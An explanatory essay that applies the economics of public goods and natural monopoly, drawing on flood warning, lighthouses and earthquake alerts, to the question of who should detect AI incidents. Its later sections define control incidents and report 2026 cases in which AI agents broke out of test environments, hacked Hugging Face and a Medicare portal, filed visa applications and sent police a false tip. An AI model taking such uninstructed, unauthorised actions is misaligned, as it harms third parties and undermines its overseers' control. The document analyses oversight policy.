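# Early Warning as a Public Good and a Natural Monopoly: Who Should Run AI Incident Detection

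## Public goods, natural monopoly and the five stages of a warning system

An early warning system gathers signs of danger, interprets them and warns people while they can still act. Public agencies run most of the systems that watch for floods, storms and earthquakes. Developers, the companies and groups that train artificial intelligence (AI) models, also need warnings. Their systems sometimes cause harm or act far outside what anyone authorised, and a fault found at one developer may exist unnoticed at another. Should one body watch for AI incidents at all developers, as one agency can warn a whole country of floods?

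Economists give two reasons for treating flood warning as a public job. A warning is a public good because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and because it is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. Parts of the system are also a natural monopoly, because one supplier can do the work more cheaply than two or more could. The National Academies' *Policy and Economic Framework for Public-Purpose Environmental Information Systems* treats these as separate arguments for having the public sector collect and combine environmental data, and it counts private non-profit bodies as part of that sector. For AI, one argument might hold without the other. If incident detection were only a public good, several suppliers could do the work, but somebody would have to pay for it. A system that is only a natural monopoly needs a single supplier, which could cover its costs with customers'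 fees.

### How people use a warning

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson set out a theory of what he called collective consumption goods in a paper of two and a half pages (Pickhardt 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*). His test was whether one person's consumption of a good leaves less for others. If it doesn't, the good is non-rival. A few years later Richard Musgrave proposed testing instead whether the supplier can keep people from using the good. If the supplier can't, the good is non-excludable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the now-standard definition of a public good as one that is both non-rival and non-excludable. A flood siren is a public good because one household's hearing it doesn't make it quieter for another, and the town can't silence it only for a street that refused to contribute.

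A club good passes only Samuelson's test. A cinema can show a film to a hundred people as easily as to ten, but it can turn away anyone without a ticket. A bulletin on AI faults that went only to paying members would be a club good.

Whether something is a public good or a club good depends on law and technology as well as on the good itself. Radio broadcasts were open to anyone with a receiver until digital transmission made it practical to exclude listeners. Information is especially hard to restrict, as a hypothetical case from the National Academies shows. A dataset costs $100 million to produce and the producer expects 10,000 sales, so it must charge at least $10,000 a copy to break even. If buyers may pass copies on, a middleman can buy one copy and sell a hundred at $100 each. A second middleman can then buy one of those and sell ten at $10 each. The price falls towards the cost of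 copying, and the producer never recovers the $100 million. A members' bulletin therefore remains a club good only as long as the members keep it to themselves.

People have less reason to pay for a good when those who don't pay can't be excluded from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who each value a radio station at 100, when building it costs 150. If they split the cost, each ends up 25 ahead. If one pays the whole bill, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, so the station is never built. LIRNEasia (2005), a communications policy research organisation, applied this reasoning to disaster warning. It described an all-hazards warning system as a public good that markets will undersupply, and named two classic remedies: funding it through taxes or bundling it with something people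 do buy.

### What a warning costs to produce

Macmillan's *Public Goods*, a textbook chapter, points out that a public good is like any other good on the cost side, because the definition covers joint consumption and not how the good is produced.

Natural monopoly is entirely about cost. William Baumol gave the modern definition in 1977, which the economist Eli Noam quotes: an industry in which “multifirm production is more costly than production by a monopoly”. The formal test is subadditivity. Write C(q) for the cost of producing a quantity q. Cost is subadditive when

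C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

that is, when producing the whole quantity together costs less than producing it in separate parts. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, states the test for any number of suppliers, and adds that for a true natural monopoly it must hold at every level of output up to what the market demands.

In an invented example of the test, an analysis centre costs 10 to set up and 2 for each developer it connects. One centre for six developers costs 22, while two centres with three developers each cost 16 apiece, or 32 together. The extra 10 is the second set-up cost, which buys no additional connections. Sending an engineer to go through each developer's logs on site, by contrast, might cost 8 per developer with no shared set-up cost. Visiting six developers then costs 48 whether one organisation makes all the visits or two make three each. Merging saves nothing,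 so this task is not a natural monopoly.

Joskow shows that a single supplier can pass the test even when its average cost is rising, though it may fail at higher outputs. Take a supplier whose costs are 1 + q². Its average cost falls until output reaches 1 and rises afterwards. Yet one supplier remains cheaper than two up to an output of about 1.4, because a second supplier would have to pay the fixed cost of 1 again. At an output of 2, one supplier costs 5, while two suppliers producing 1 each cost 4 in total. So a single centre may still be the cheapest arrangement after it has grown unwieldy, but two may be cheaper once there is enough work for both. The test compares the cost of doing the same job in one place or in several, so it doesn't help in judging whether a second centre would catch something the first had missed.

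Each property can occur without the other. Street lighting is a public good, but if every lamp costs the same to put up, ten contractors can light a town as cheaply as one. Piped water is a natural monopoly because laying two sets of mains down the same street is wasteful. It is not a public good, because the company can cut off a household that does not pay, and no one else can use the water a household consumes.

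Public goods and natural monopolies often occur together, and Helm explains why in *Public Goods and Zero Marginal Costs*. Networks such as roads, grids and sewers cost a great deal to build. An extra user adds almost nothing to the cost, which makes them non-rival, and a second network would double the construction costs, which favours monopoly. But the cost of an extra user depends on who counts as a user. In the example of the analysis centre, connecting one more developer costs 2, while one more reader of the centre's findings costs nothing. The findings are therefore non-rival. Whether one centre should connect every developer depends on the costs of connecting and analysing, which have to be estimated separately.

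### Who owns the service and who pays for it

Even if some part of AI incident detection were both a public good and a natural monopoly, it would not follow that a government department should run it. Economists learned this from lighthouses, which for a century had been their standard example of something only government could supply. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that nobody can make a ship at sea pay a toll, so nobody would build a lighthouse for profit unless the state rewarded them from a compulsory levy.

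Coase (1974) examined the British record in *The Lighthouse in Economics* and found that private individuals had built lighthouses and charged ships for their use. Between 1610 and 1675, Trinity House, a seamen's guild with legal authority over English seamarks, built no lighthouses, while private individuals built at least ten. A builder would get a patent from the Crown, which gave the right to charge ships presumed to have benefited from the light. Agents, commonly customs officials, collected the toll in port, at so much per ton for each lighthouse the ship had passed. By 1820 private owners and organisations ran 22 of the 46 lighthouses in England and Wales, and private individuals had originally built 34 of the 46. An Act of 1836 put all English lighthouses under Trinity House, which bought out the last private owners for just under £1.2 million, including £445,000 for the Skerries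 light.

Coase concluded only that economists should stop citing the lighthouse as a service that government alone could provide. He added that his paper did not settle how best to organise or finance lighthouses.

Lighthouse keepers never put out the lamp when a passing ship had not paid. The toll worked because the Crown had made it a legal debt that customs officials could collect in harbour. *Organizations and efficiency in lighthouse provision* (Dunn, Bogart and colleagues, 2021) recounts Van Zandt's 1993 objection that the state secured the tolls and the property rights, so the system was a mixed one rather than a market. The objection weakens Coase's case for private enterprise but strengthens the point about ownership. A government can make the beneficiaries pay for a service and let someone else run it. It could do the same for a shared body, meaning any organisation, public or private,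 that receives and analyses incident information from several developers.

Samuelson also objected that tolls are wasteful even where they work. Serving one more ship costs the lighthouse nothing, so society loses when a charge keeps any ship away. Coase thought the loss trivial. In 1971–72 light dues came to £8.9 million, well under 1% of the roughly £1,400 million in annual costs for ships trading with the United Kingdom. But Bogart, Dunn and colleagues, in *Organizations and efficiency in public services*, cite an estimate of 4–7% of voyage costs in the eighteenth-century coastal coal trade, where profit margins were thin. Samuelson's worry had more force then, when private owners were collecting the dues.

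Historians still disagree about how well the private lights performed. *The Coasean analysis of lighthouse financing* (Bertrand, 2006) disputes Coase's picture of a relatively efficient private system. Taylor's *Private Property, Public Interest, and the Role of the State* describes owners who in many cases grew rich on the tolls, until shipowners, merchants and the radical MP Joseph Hume pushed the government into abolishing private ownership. *The lightship in economics* (Candela and Geloso, 2018) instead blames Trinity House, which opposed privately owned lightships (moored vessels carrying a lamp). By keeping competitors out, Trinity House drove up the prices that were later used to justify nationalisation.

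Bogart and colleagues have the best numbers so far, taken from a parliamentary inquiry of 1834. Around 1832, private lights charged ships more than Trinity House did and had higher operating costs. Trinity House also paid its collecting agents a lower commission in the same ports. Bogart and colleagues attribute the lower commission to the bargaining power of its larger network and its greater use of customs officers already in place. An agent can collect for twenty lights with about as much effort as for one, so this is an ordinary economy of scale in one part of the service. Harbour authorities, which maintained nearby lights along with their piers and docks, had the lowest maintenance costs of all.

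These figures show that the private lights charged more, but they can't show what private lights would have charged if Trinity House had let newcomers in, so they don't refute Candela and Geloso's argument. The threat of reform also seems to have lowered dues more than the change of owner did. Dues fell between 1820 and 1834, while Parliament was threatening reform, and hardly changed between 1834 and 1844, the decade of the transfer.

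Trinity House, the organisation that prevailed, was a guild rather than a government department. Most of its members were merchant captains or shipowners, the people who needed the lights. In that respect it resembles a consortium that AI developers might set up to watch for incidents. One large difference is that a developer may lose customers or a lawsuit when the shared body attributes an incident to it, whereas shipowners gained from every rock that a light marked.

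A natural monopoly can also be publicly or privately owned. According to Joskow, regulated private companies supply nearly all piped gas and telephone service in the United States, while public bodies supply about a fifth of the electricity and a much larger share of the water. In 1968, Harold Demsetz proposed another option for markets where competition between suppliers would be wasteful. The government invites companies to bid for the right to be the only supplier and awards the contract to the one that offers the lowest price, so competition among bidders keeps the price down.

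Joskow thinks the idea fits services such as rubbish collection and ambulances, where the equipment can move to another town, the buyer can easily describe the service, and the contracts can be short. It also needs enough independent bidders. Oliver Williamson objected in 1976 that the classic natural monopolies don't meet these conditions. Their assets are long-lived and fixed in place, conditions change in ways that no contract foresees, and the current supplier knows far more than any challenger when the contract is next put out to bid. Victor Goldberg added that an authority that must keep renegotiating such a contract has in effect become a regulator. American cities tried franchises for gas, water and electricity around the end of the nineteenth century, and many of the contracts broke down in roughly these ways. Cable television franchises seem to have gone better.

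For AI incidents, this suggests putting only some tasks out to tender. A buyer can specify secure database hosting in a contract and later switch suppliers. Judging whether three odd reports from three developers come from the same fault is much harder to specify, and after five years the organisation doing it would have knowledge and confidential relationships that no rival bidder could match.

### The five stages

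A warning system is a chain of five stages with different tasks and costs, so the question of whether one body should run it is better asked of each stage than of the whole system.

| Stage | In a flood | In an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A gauge records the height of a river | A developer's monitoring picks up what a system did |
| Reporting | The reading travels to the flood agency | The developer tells someone outside the company |
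| Pooling | Readings from many gauges go into one national dataset | Reports from several developers go into one record |
| Assessment | Forecasters work out how high the water will rise, and when | Analysts work out how serious the event is and who else may have the same fault |
| Warning | An alert goes out to people in the river's path | A notice goes out to people who could suffer harm or prevent it |

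The stages of a warning system differ in how far they are public goods or natural monopolies. Ten more gauges cost about ten times as much as one, whoever installs them. A national dataset and a forecasting model look more like the analysis centre, with a high initial cost that would be wasteful to duplicate. The final alert is the closest to a pure public good. A country could sensibly have many organisations reading gauges, a single dataset, and several broadcasters passing on the alert.

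Each stage also depends on the one before it. A perfect forecasting model is useless for a river whose readings never arrive. In a flood system, getting the readings is mostly an engineering problem, because the agency chooses where to put the gauges and an automatic gauge sends its readings without anyone deciding whether to. With AI, the developer has a stake in what the readings show, and it owns the instruments, reads them first and chooses what to pass on.

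### AI incidents, control incidents and near misses

A body monitoring AI developers would first have to define what it was looking for, whereas a river gauge measures a single quantity. An AI incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or seriously exceeds what it was authorised to do. This includes a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, a fraudster's use of a model to write scam messages, and a system that breaks out of its test environment.

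The last of these belongs to a narrower class defined in October 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is a set of ten voluntary practices, including one on notifying government. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US administration's current name for AI in general and does not mean machines cleverer than people.

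The document is mainly about agents, AI systems that can act by themselves in pursuit of a goal. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the measures that maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the actions. If an agent obeys a malicious command hidden in a web page (a prompt injection), the agencies do not treat the resulting action as the primary cause of a control incident, because the agent was following an instruction. The fraudster's scam messages are excluded for the same reason.

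An agent that copies itself to an unauthorised server inside the developer's own network has caused a control incident, even if nobody outside is affected. So has an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery it was supposed to leave alone, even if no hacking is involved. The agencies distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents by the role of the computer system. In a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. The two can overlap, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to.

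The agencies define a near miss as an occurrence that did not lead to a control incident but carried a “reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk” of one. For example, engineers might find that an agent has had a password to the outside network for a week without using it. A later agent might exploit the same gap in the controls. The term can be extended to AI incidents of every kind, to mean an event that plausibly could have become an incident but did not.

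These definitions require a good deal of judgement about whether an action was "significant", whether it breached an implicit policy, and whether a risk was reasonably foreseeable. A flood agency can publish the river height that counts as a flood, and anyone with a measuring pole can check it. But when a control incident happens inside a developer's own systems, the first person to apply the definition will usually be an employee of that developer.

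## Why flood and weather warnings are mostly publicly run

River gauging has been a federal job in the United States since 1890. The weather service's founding statute of that year, in its current form, makes the Secretary of Commerce responsible for forecasts, storm warnings, flood signals and “the gauging and reporting of rivers” (quoted in National Research Council, *Fair Weather*, 2003). These duties cover every stage of a warning system, from the gauge to the alert, although another federal body, the US Geological Survey, runs most of the country's river gauges. The economic reasons for public provision are strong at some stages and weak at others.

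### The two tests applied to a river

The National Academies compare an environmental information system to a tree. The roots are the collection of measurements from many instruments and organisations. In the trunk, specialists check the measurements and combine them into a small set of core products, such as a verified rainfall record. The branches are services built from these products for particular groups of users, and the leaves are the ways people use those services. Detection and reporting belong to the roots, pooling belongs to the trunk, and assessment starts in the trunk and continues into the branches. The Academies recommend that taxpayers fund the roots and trunk, and that private firms work mainly on the branches.

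Most of the cost of weather data lies in collecting it, according to Bretherton (2003), in a symposium talk in *The Role, Value, and Limits of S&T Data and Information*. The US National Weather Service had a 2003 budget of $88 million for collecting data, excluding satellites, while sending someone a copy over the internet cost next to nothing. Detection is a natural monopoly because a second organisation gauging the same rivers would spend as much as the first and add little new information. High cost alone wouldn't make it one, since a gauge costs about the same whoever installs it.

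The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *Submission to the Productivity Commission Inquiry into Cost Recovery Arrangements* (2000) notes that the cost of a weather service depends much more on the area it covers than on the number of people it serves. This favours one network per territory, which is roughly what the world has. National services exchange readings free of charge under the World Meteorological Organization. The Bureau estimated that if countries sold the data to one another instead, Australia would have to pay two to ten times as much, or more, for the same standard of service. The Bureau was defending its budget at the time, so the range deserves some caution.

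The monopoly argument is strongest for pooling data. Two firms selling the same national rainfall record can compete only on price, and the National Academies expect only one to survive in the long run. The survivor would charge more than the cost of copying, so some people who could have used the record would go without it. Even a monopolist might not cover its costs. The National Research Council reports that sales of weather data in Europe failed to pay for the instruments. A private owner would also have reason to restrict access, and Bretherton argues that outsiders must be able to check both the data and the methods used to pool them for the results to be believed.

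The cost test favours a single forecasting model too, although it ignores what forecasters learn by comparing the output of several centres.

The tree model fits the last stage, distribution, less well. It puts distribution in the branches, where firms can compete, yet a general flood warning is as much a public good as anything in the trunk. Freebairn and Zillman (2002), in *Funding meteorological services*, deal with this by sorting services by who uses them. They favour tax funding and free access for the basic infrastructure and for general forecasts and warnings, since these are non-rival and excluding people would be expensive. For specialised services to small groups, they favour a fee equal to the extra cost of producing the service, rather than no fee or a higher one that would help pay for the gauges and satellites.

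The Bureau was already charging in roughly this way:

| Service | What the user pays |
|---|---|
| General forecasts and warnings through the mass media and internet | Nothing |
| The same information by phone or fax | The cost of access |
| Special services for aviation and defence | The extra cost of producing them |
| Forecasts and investigations for individual customers | A commercial rate |

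In 1999–2000 the Bureau's operations cost 202.9 million Australian dollars, including 125.3 million for basic infrastructure. Charges recovered 30.4 million, or 15% of the total, with the largest share, 13 million, coming from aviation. The Bureau charged wherever it thought it reasonably could, but still relied on taxpayers for most of its budget. It also opposed funding infrastructure from commercial income, because private firms might later take over the commercial work and leave the gauges without funds.

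Competition works better for tailored products. A farmer deciding when to spray a field will pay for a forecast of the wind over that field, and the forecaster can easily withhold it from the neighbours. The National Academies add that the market has to be large enough to support several firms, and that this market also becomes a monopoly if one firm can produce the whole range of products more cheaply than several could.

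### What flood warnings are worth

A public good isn't always worth its cost, but one estimate suggests that flood warnings in Europe are. In *The monetary benefit of early flood warnings in Europe*, Pappenberger, Cloke and colleagues (2015) estimate that the European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) yields about €400 in benefits for every euro invested. EFAS feeds weather forecasts into a model of Europe's rivers and can give up to ten days' notice of a flood.

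Taxpayers fund EFAS, but it distributes its live alerts as a club good, sending them only to partners that have signed an access agreement. At the time of the study, these partners included more than 40 national and regional services. National authorities decide whether to warn the public.

The main calculation has four steps:

1. An international disaster database puts European flood damage at an average of €3,325 million a year between 2000 and 2013.
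2. Earlier research suggests that early warning lets people prevent 32.85% of the damage. With perfect forecasts, that would save €1,092 million a year.
3. In a rerun of the system on the weather of 2012 and 2013, EFAS caught about 55% of floods. The annual saving falls to €607 million.
4. The costs are €21.8 million for the four operational centres and about €20 million for ten years of development. Over 20 years, with future savings discounted at 5% a year, the return is €159 per euro.

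The headline figure of 400 is thus two and a half times the study's base case. Pappenberger and colleagues reach it by multiplying the damage by 2.54, the highest of three allowances for indirect losses such as disrupted transport. They ran 19 variations, and the table shows the most informative ones.

| Assumption | Return per euro after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Base case | €159 |
| Authorities operate flood defences and nobody does anything else | €155 |
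| People move belongings or evacuate them, and nothing else | €28 |
| People fit temporary protection to buildings, and nothing else | €0.02 |
| The system misses no floods | €286 |
| Floods do only a tenth of the recorded damage | €16 |
| Indirect losses at the highest allowance | €403 |

Nearly all the benefit of flood warnings comes from authorities closing gates and putting up barriers. A perfect forecast would not quite double the return, while removing the flood defences would cut it to a small fraction. A warning is therefore worth far more to a town with a floodgate than to one where residents can only move furniture upstairs.

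The calculation also assumes that authorities act on every EFAS warning and that their own national systems would not have produced the same savings. Both assumptions favour EFAS, but even if national services would have achieved 99% of the savings anyway, EFAS would still return about €1.60 for every euro spent.

A more awkward omission is the cost of protective action, which the study treats as negligible. In the rerun, EFAS issued an average of 14.2 alerts a year, of which 9.5 were false alarms. Van Houtven's *Economic Value of Flood Forecasts and Early Warning Systems*, a review of 66 studies published between 1970 and 2023, cites American research that put the cost of moving property out of a flood's way at 3–8% of the damage it could prevent. At 8%, with two false alarms for every flood correctly forecast, the cost would use up about a quarter of the saving. That wouldn't overturn the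 result, though closing floodgates and putting up barriers may cost more than moving property.

The least reliable number in these estimates is the share of damage that warnings prevent. Much of the early evidence is expert opinion about what households could save if everyone heard the warning and knew what to do. British surveys from the early 2000s compared what households with and without warnings actually saved. Warned households avoided 55% of the potential damage to movable belongings when they had less than eight hours' notice, and 71% when they had more. But three-quarters of the households that received no warning also took action, and they avoided 45%. The warnings therefore added 10 to 26 percentage points.

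German researchers have surveyed flood victims repeatedly since 2002 and found surprisingly little evidence linking warnings to lower household losses. In one survey, households with longer notice tended to report higher losses. Van Houtven suspects this is because cause and effect are hard to separate, rather than because warnings don't work. The places facing the worst flooding may well get the earliest warnings. None of the 66 studies measured how many deaths or injuries warnings prevent, which is a large gap because saving lives is a main purpose of warnings.

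Other estimates vary widely. Studies cited by Pappenberger and colleagues put the return at about 500 to 1 for Bangladesh but slightly below break-even for Sri Lanka, where floods were rarer. The estimated return on a 2023 proposal for cheap flood sensors across the United States was between 1 to 1 and 1.4 to 1. Flood warnings probably repay their cost where floods are frequent and somebody has the means to respond, but the evidence doesn't support any single ratio, especially one as high as 400 to 1.

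### Why people may ignore a good warning

Insurance can weaken the response to a warning. *The public economics of forecasting and insurance* (Davies and Slivinski, 2013) illustrates this with a car owner who faces a risk of hail. Hail comes with probability p and does damage d, and parking under cover costs a. Without a forecast, the owner parks under cover only if the expected damage, pd, exceeds a.

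Now suppose that a forecast is right with probability Q, whether or not hail is coming. After a hail warning, the owner's estimate of the chance of hail rises to

q = Qp / [Qp + (1 − Q)(1 − p)]

If insurance pays a share θ of the damage, the owner will cover the car only when q(1 − θ)d is greater than a.

An invented example shows how insurance can lead a car owner to ignore a hail warning. The chance of hail is 5%, hail would do $2,000 of damage, and sheltering the car costs $200. Without a warning, the expected loss is $100, so the owner leaves the car outside. A warning that is right 80% of the time raises the chance of hail to 17% and the expected loss to about $350, so the owner pays for shelter. If insurance would refund 60% of the damage, the owner's expected loss after the same warning is only about $140, and the owner ignores it. An uninsured owner will respond once forecasts are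 right 68% of the time, but an insured one needs 86%.

Davies and Slivinski find that widespread insurance doesn't change how much a country should spend on forecasting, provided that the best level of spending already buys warnings that insured people will heed. Insurance transfers the loss without changing its size. When insured owners start to protect their cars, claims fall and fairly priced premiums fall with them, so society gains as much as it would if nobody had insurance.

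Tax-funded compensation lets people settle in a hurricane zone without bearing the full expected loss, so more people and businesses move there than would be best for the country's total wealth. A good warning system attracts still more of them by making the region safer. The compensation bill goes up, but total wealth can rise too, because the region has become a better place to live and work.

The model is theoretical and assumes people care only about their average gains and losses. It lets people differ in what they stand to lose, and some of them sensibly ignore even the best affordable warnings. A low response rate is therefore weak evidence that a warning system is bad.

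### What private suppliers can do

Private forecasters already supply many of the tailored services, and some own instruments that supplement the public network. They may have to pay damages for a careless forecast, whereas courts dismiss most claims over federal forecasts on grounds of immunity. The National Research Council doesn't consider this liability risk a serious barrier, since firms limit it by contract and buy insurance.

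Firms can also supply the underlying data. Bretherton accepts that the government should buy satellite data from a company when that is cheapest, as long as it buys full rights to the data. If it can't afford those rights, he thinks it should buy less data. The National Academies' *Reconciling the Views of the Stakeholders* warns that a private market for environmental measurements may become a monopoly, or may fail and leave a gap in the long-term record. Such a gap is permanent, because nobody can take the missed measurements later.

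Getting people to pay for general warnings is harder. In a survey that Van Houtven describes, farmers in the flood-prone Red River basin of Minnesota and North Dakota offered an average of about $13 a year for better flood predictions. Van Houtven thinks this may understate what the predictions were worth to them, because the survey asked for a voluntary contribution and each farmer could hope others would pay.

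After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, LIRNEasia suggested bundling warnings with something people already want to buy. This gets around the problem because nobody has to collect a separate payment for the warnings.

Google's earthquake alerts do this on a very large scale. The motion sensor in an Android phone can pick up the first tremors of an earthquake if the phone is lying still. The phone then sends a signal and its rough location to Google's servers, which check whether many phones are shaking in a pattern that fits an earthquake. If so, the servers alert phones farther away. The alerts travel faster than the seismic waves, so some people are warned before the ground shakes. Because the phones' owners have already paid for the sensors, the detection network costs far less than a conventional one and can cover countries that have never built one.

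*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, by Allen, Barski and colleagues (Science, 2025), covers three years of the system's operation. The system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month. It sent alerts in 98 countries, about 18 million a month for some 60 earthquakes. Among people who gave feedback, 85% had felt shaking. The alert reached 36% before the shaking began, 28% during it and 23% afterwards. Respondents chose to answer, so these shares may not hold for everyone who received an alert.

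The system's worst failure came in Turkey in February 2023, when it badly underestimated a magnitude 7.8 earthquake, the first of two that together killed more than 50,000 people. The BBC reported in 2025 that Google had sent only 469 of its most urgent alerts for that earthquake, though about 10 million people could have had up to 35 seconds' warning. Around half a million people got a weaker notification designed for light shaking. When Google's researchers later reran the event with improved software, the system sent the urgent alert to 10 million phones.

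Public seismic networks also misjudge large earthquakes, so the error tells us little about private ownership. The delay in explaining it is more relevant. Google had earlier told the BBC that the system performed well, and outsiders could not check because only Google had the phone data and the record of alerts. The full account took more than two years to appear. Phone alerts show that a company can pay for the instruments and deliver free warnings to much of the world, but also that everyone else then depends heavily on what the company chooses to disclose.

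### The US dispute in 2026

One weakness of public ownership is that a single government can cut the budget for the whole network. In February 2025, the Trump administration began cutting staff at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather service's parent agency. It fired about 880 people and moved the next month to eliminate more than 1,000 further posts, according to *Senate moves to strengthen NOAA forecasting with $2.9 billion proposal* (Skinner, 2026). Some weather service offices halved their balloon launches, and others suspended them for a time.

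In July 2025, floods in central Texas killed more than 135 people. The weather service had issued timely warnings, and nobody has shown that the cuts caused or worsened the disaster. But the job of coordinating warnings with local emergency officials was vacant, which raised the question of whether the cuts had weakened this last stage of the warning system but not the forecasts.

The weather service has since started to rebuild. By June 2026 it was reorganising and recruiting for hundreds of vacant posts (Harvey, 2026, *National Weather Service in ‘transition’ as hurricane season begins*). It had earlier lost about 15% of its staff, and most of the new jobs are entry-level, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data*.

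A second argument concerns the satellites planned for the 2030s. The administration cut them from six to four and their kinds of instrument from five to two, which lowered the expected cost from $19.6 billion to $13 billion. *Trump Admin Cuts to Satellite Program Could Undermine Weather Forecasting* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, found it unclear whether the new satellites will even match the present ones.

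Congress has mostly resisted the cuts. On 10 November 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill that would protect certain forecasting and warning jobs from hiring freezes and modernise the radar network, at an estimated cost of $2.9 billion over five years. The House had not yet voted on it. The same week, Senate appropriators published a draft 2027 budget that rejected the administration's proposed cuts and would keep NOAA's funding flat or raise it slightly. Gerard (2026), in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents to fund federal weather*, welcomes the draft's extra $6.5 million for hiring but fears that it will go mainly to meteorologists, although recent communications failures suggest that the service also needs technicians.

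Under the draft, the government would buy more data from private firms but keep responsibility for forecasts and warnings. The draft would combine NOAA's scattered purchases of commercial data into one programme and add $4 million to acquire and test new sources, including aircraft, ships and private radar. This is close to what the National Academies recommended in 2001, provided the contracts include the rights to share the data.

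### What made public provision work

Tax funding and a single network suit flood warnings partly for economic reasons and partly because of three facts about rivers that the economic argument depends on.

A flood usually has no owner who could lose customers or be sued over a high gauge reading, so no one in the warning chain has much to gain by hiding it. The exceptions are hazards that someone controls. A dam operator, for example, decides how much water to release and may have reasons not to be fully open about a release that went wrong.

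The agency can also put its instruments where it wants them and read them itself. When someone else owns the instruments, as with commercial satellites, the agency has to negotiate for the data and for permission to share it. Google's account of the Turkish earthquakes came late because no public agency held the phone records.

Finally, a river doesn't react to being monitored, so EFAS can publish its exact alert rule without making floods harder to detect. The rule includes a greater than 30% chance of a flow so high that it occurs about once in five years. Forecasters can also test a new model on past floods, because the physics of flooding hasn't changed. People do react, as Davies and Slivinski's settlers do when they move into the hurricane zone, but their choices change how much damage a storm can do, not the storm itself.

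## Detection: who can see an AI incident

A flood agency can install gauges where it chooses, but an outsider cannot monitor an AI agent this way because the records of the agent's activity are on computers that belong to the developer, the developer's customers or others whose systems the agent reached. Often none of them has the complete record.

### What each party can observe

The developer usually sees the most. It can save a transcript of each task, including the instructions, the model's output and the agent's actions, and it also has network logs and internal test results. But its staff may not read these records in time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's own account, which says the company had missed or failed to act on several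 earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

Developers also watch some models more closely than others. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company's public Claude models have automatic filters that check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited hacking work. Testers get versions with weaker safeguards so they can measure a model's hacking ability. Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most use of advanced agents by its own staff.

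A business that uses the model sees only its own use of it, but knows what the model was supposed to do. An agent's payment to a new supplier may look normal in a transcript but break the firm's purchasing rules. Some business contracts also bar the developer from keeping transcripts, so the customer may hold the only copy. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, describes a new OpenAI framework through which users can report misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that depart from what people intended.

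Victims see an incident's effects but have to guess at its cause. Hugging Face detected and contained the July attack and worked out that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, but it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police.

Cloud providers, which rent out the computers that many models run on, can measure how much computing a customer uses and how much data flows in and out. A sudden burst of outgoing traffic might be a sign of an incident. But contracts and encryption usually keep providers from reading the content, so they would struggle to tell a runaway agent from a busy one. A developer with its own data centres, such as Google, has no separate provider to notice an incident.

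An outside evaluator, which tests models for their developers or for a government, can see its own tests in detail but nothing beyond them. Governments that don't run their own tests depend mostly on what others tell them. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, disclosed in August 2026 that agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had tried to hack real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. An oversight letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar recounts the episode.

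### Five incidents in 2026

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | When others heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Hugging Face learned whose agents they were on 20 July, and the public on 21 July |
| An OpenAI agent gets into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and staff read the message on 11 September |
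| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems during a test | May | Irregular, the outside tester, which told Google in late July | The public heard on 18 September |
| Anthropic's model files 20 visa applications on a live US government site | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, by early October | The government heard by 9 October |
| Anthropic's model sends a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, in late September | The police heard on 7 October, and the public on 9 October |

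The dates of the Hugging Face attack come from Hugging Face's account, as reported by Fortune (2026). The rest comes from OpenAI's timeline, which the programmer Simon Willison sets out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it had been affected. Three days later, OpenAI began investigating its own agents. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its agents were the attackers. (According to Wheatley's article, Hugging Face informed OpenAI several weeks after the event, which doesn't fit these dates.) The breach later led to an investigation by METR, an outside evaluator, and to a dispute over whether European law had required OpenAI to report it.

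The Medicare case has the fullest public record because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence in Australian time. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company came across the incident while reviewing “billions of agent evaluation and training runs” and had documented it by 12 August.

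OpenAI then took 29 days to tell Services Australia, and sent its email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that the company accepted it should have passed on preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first.

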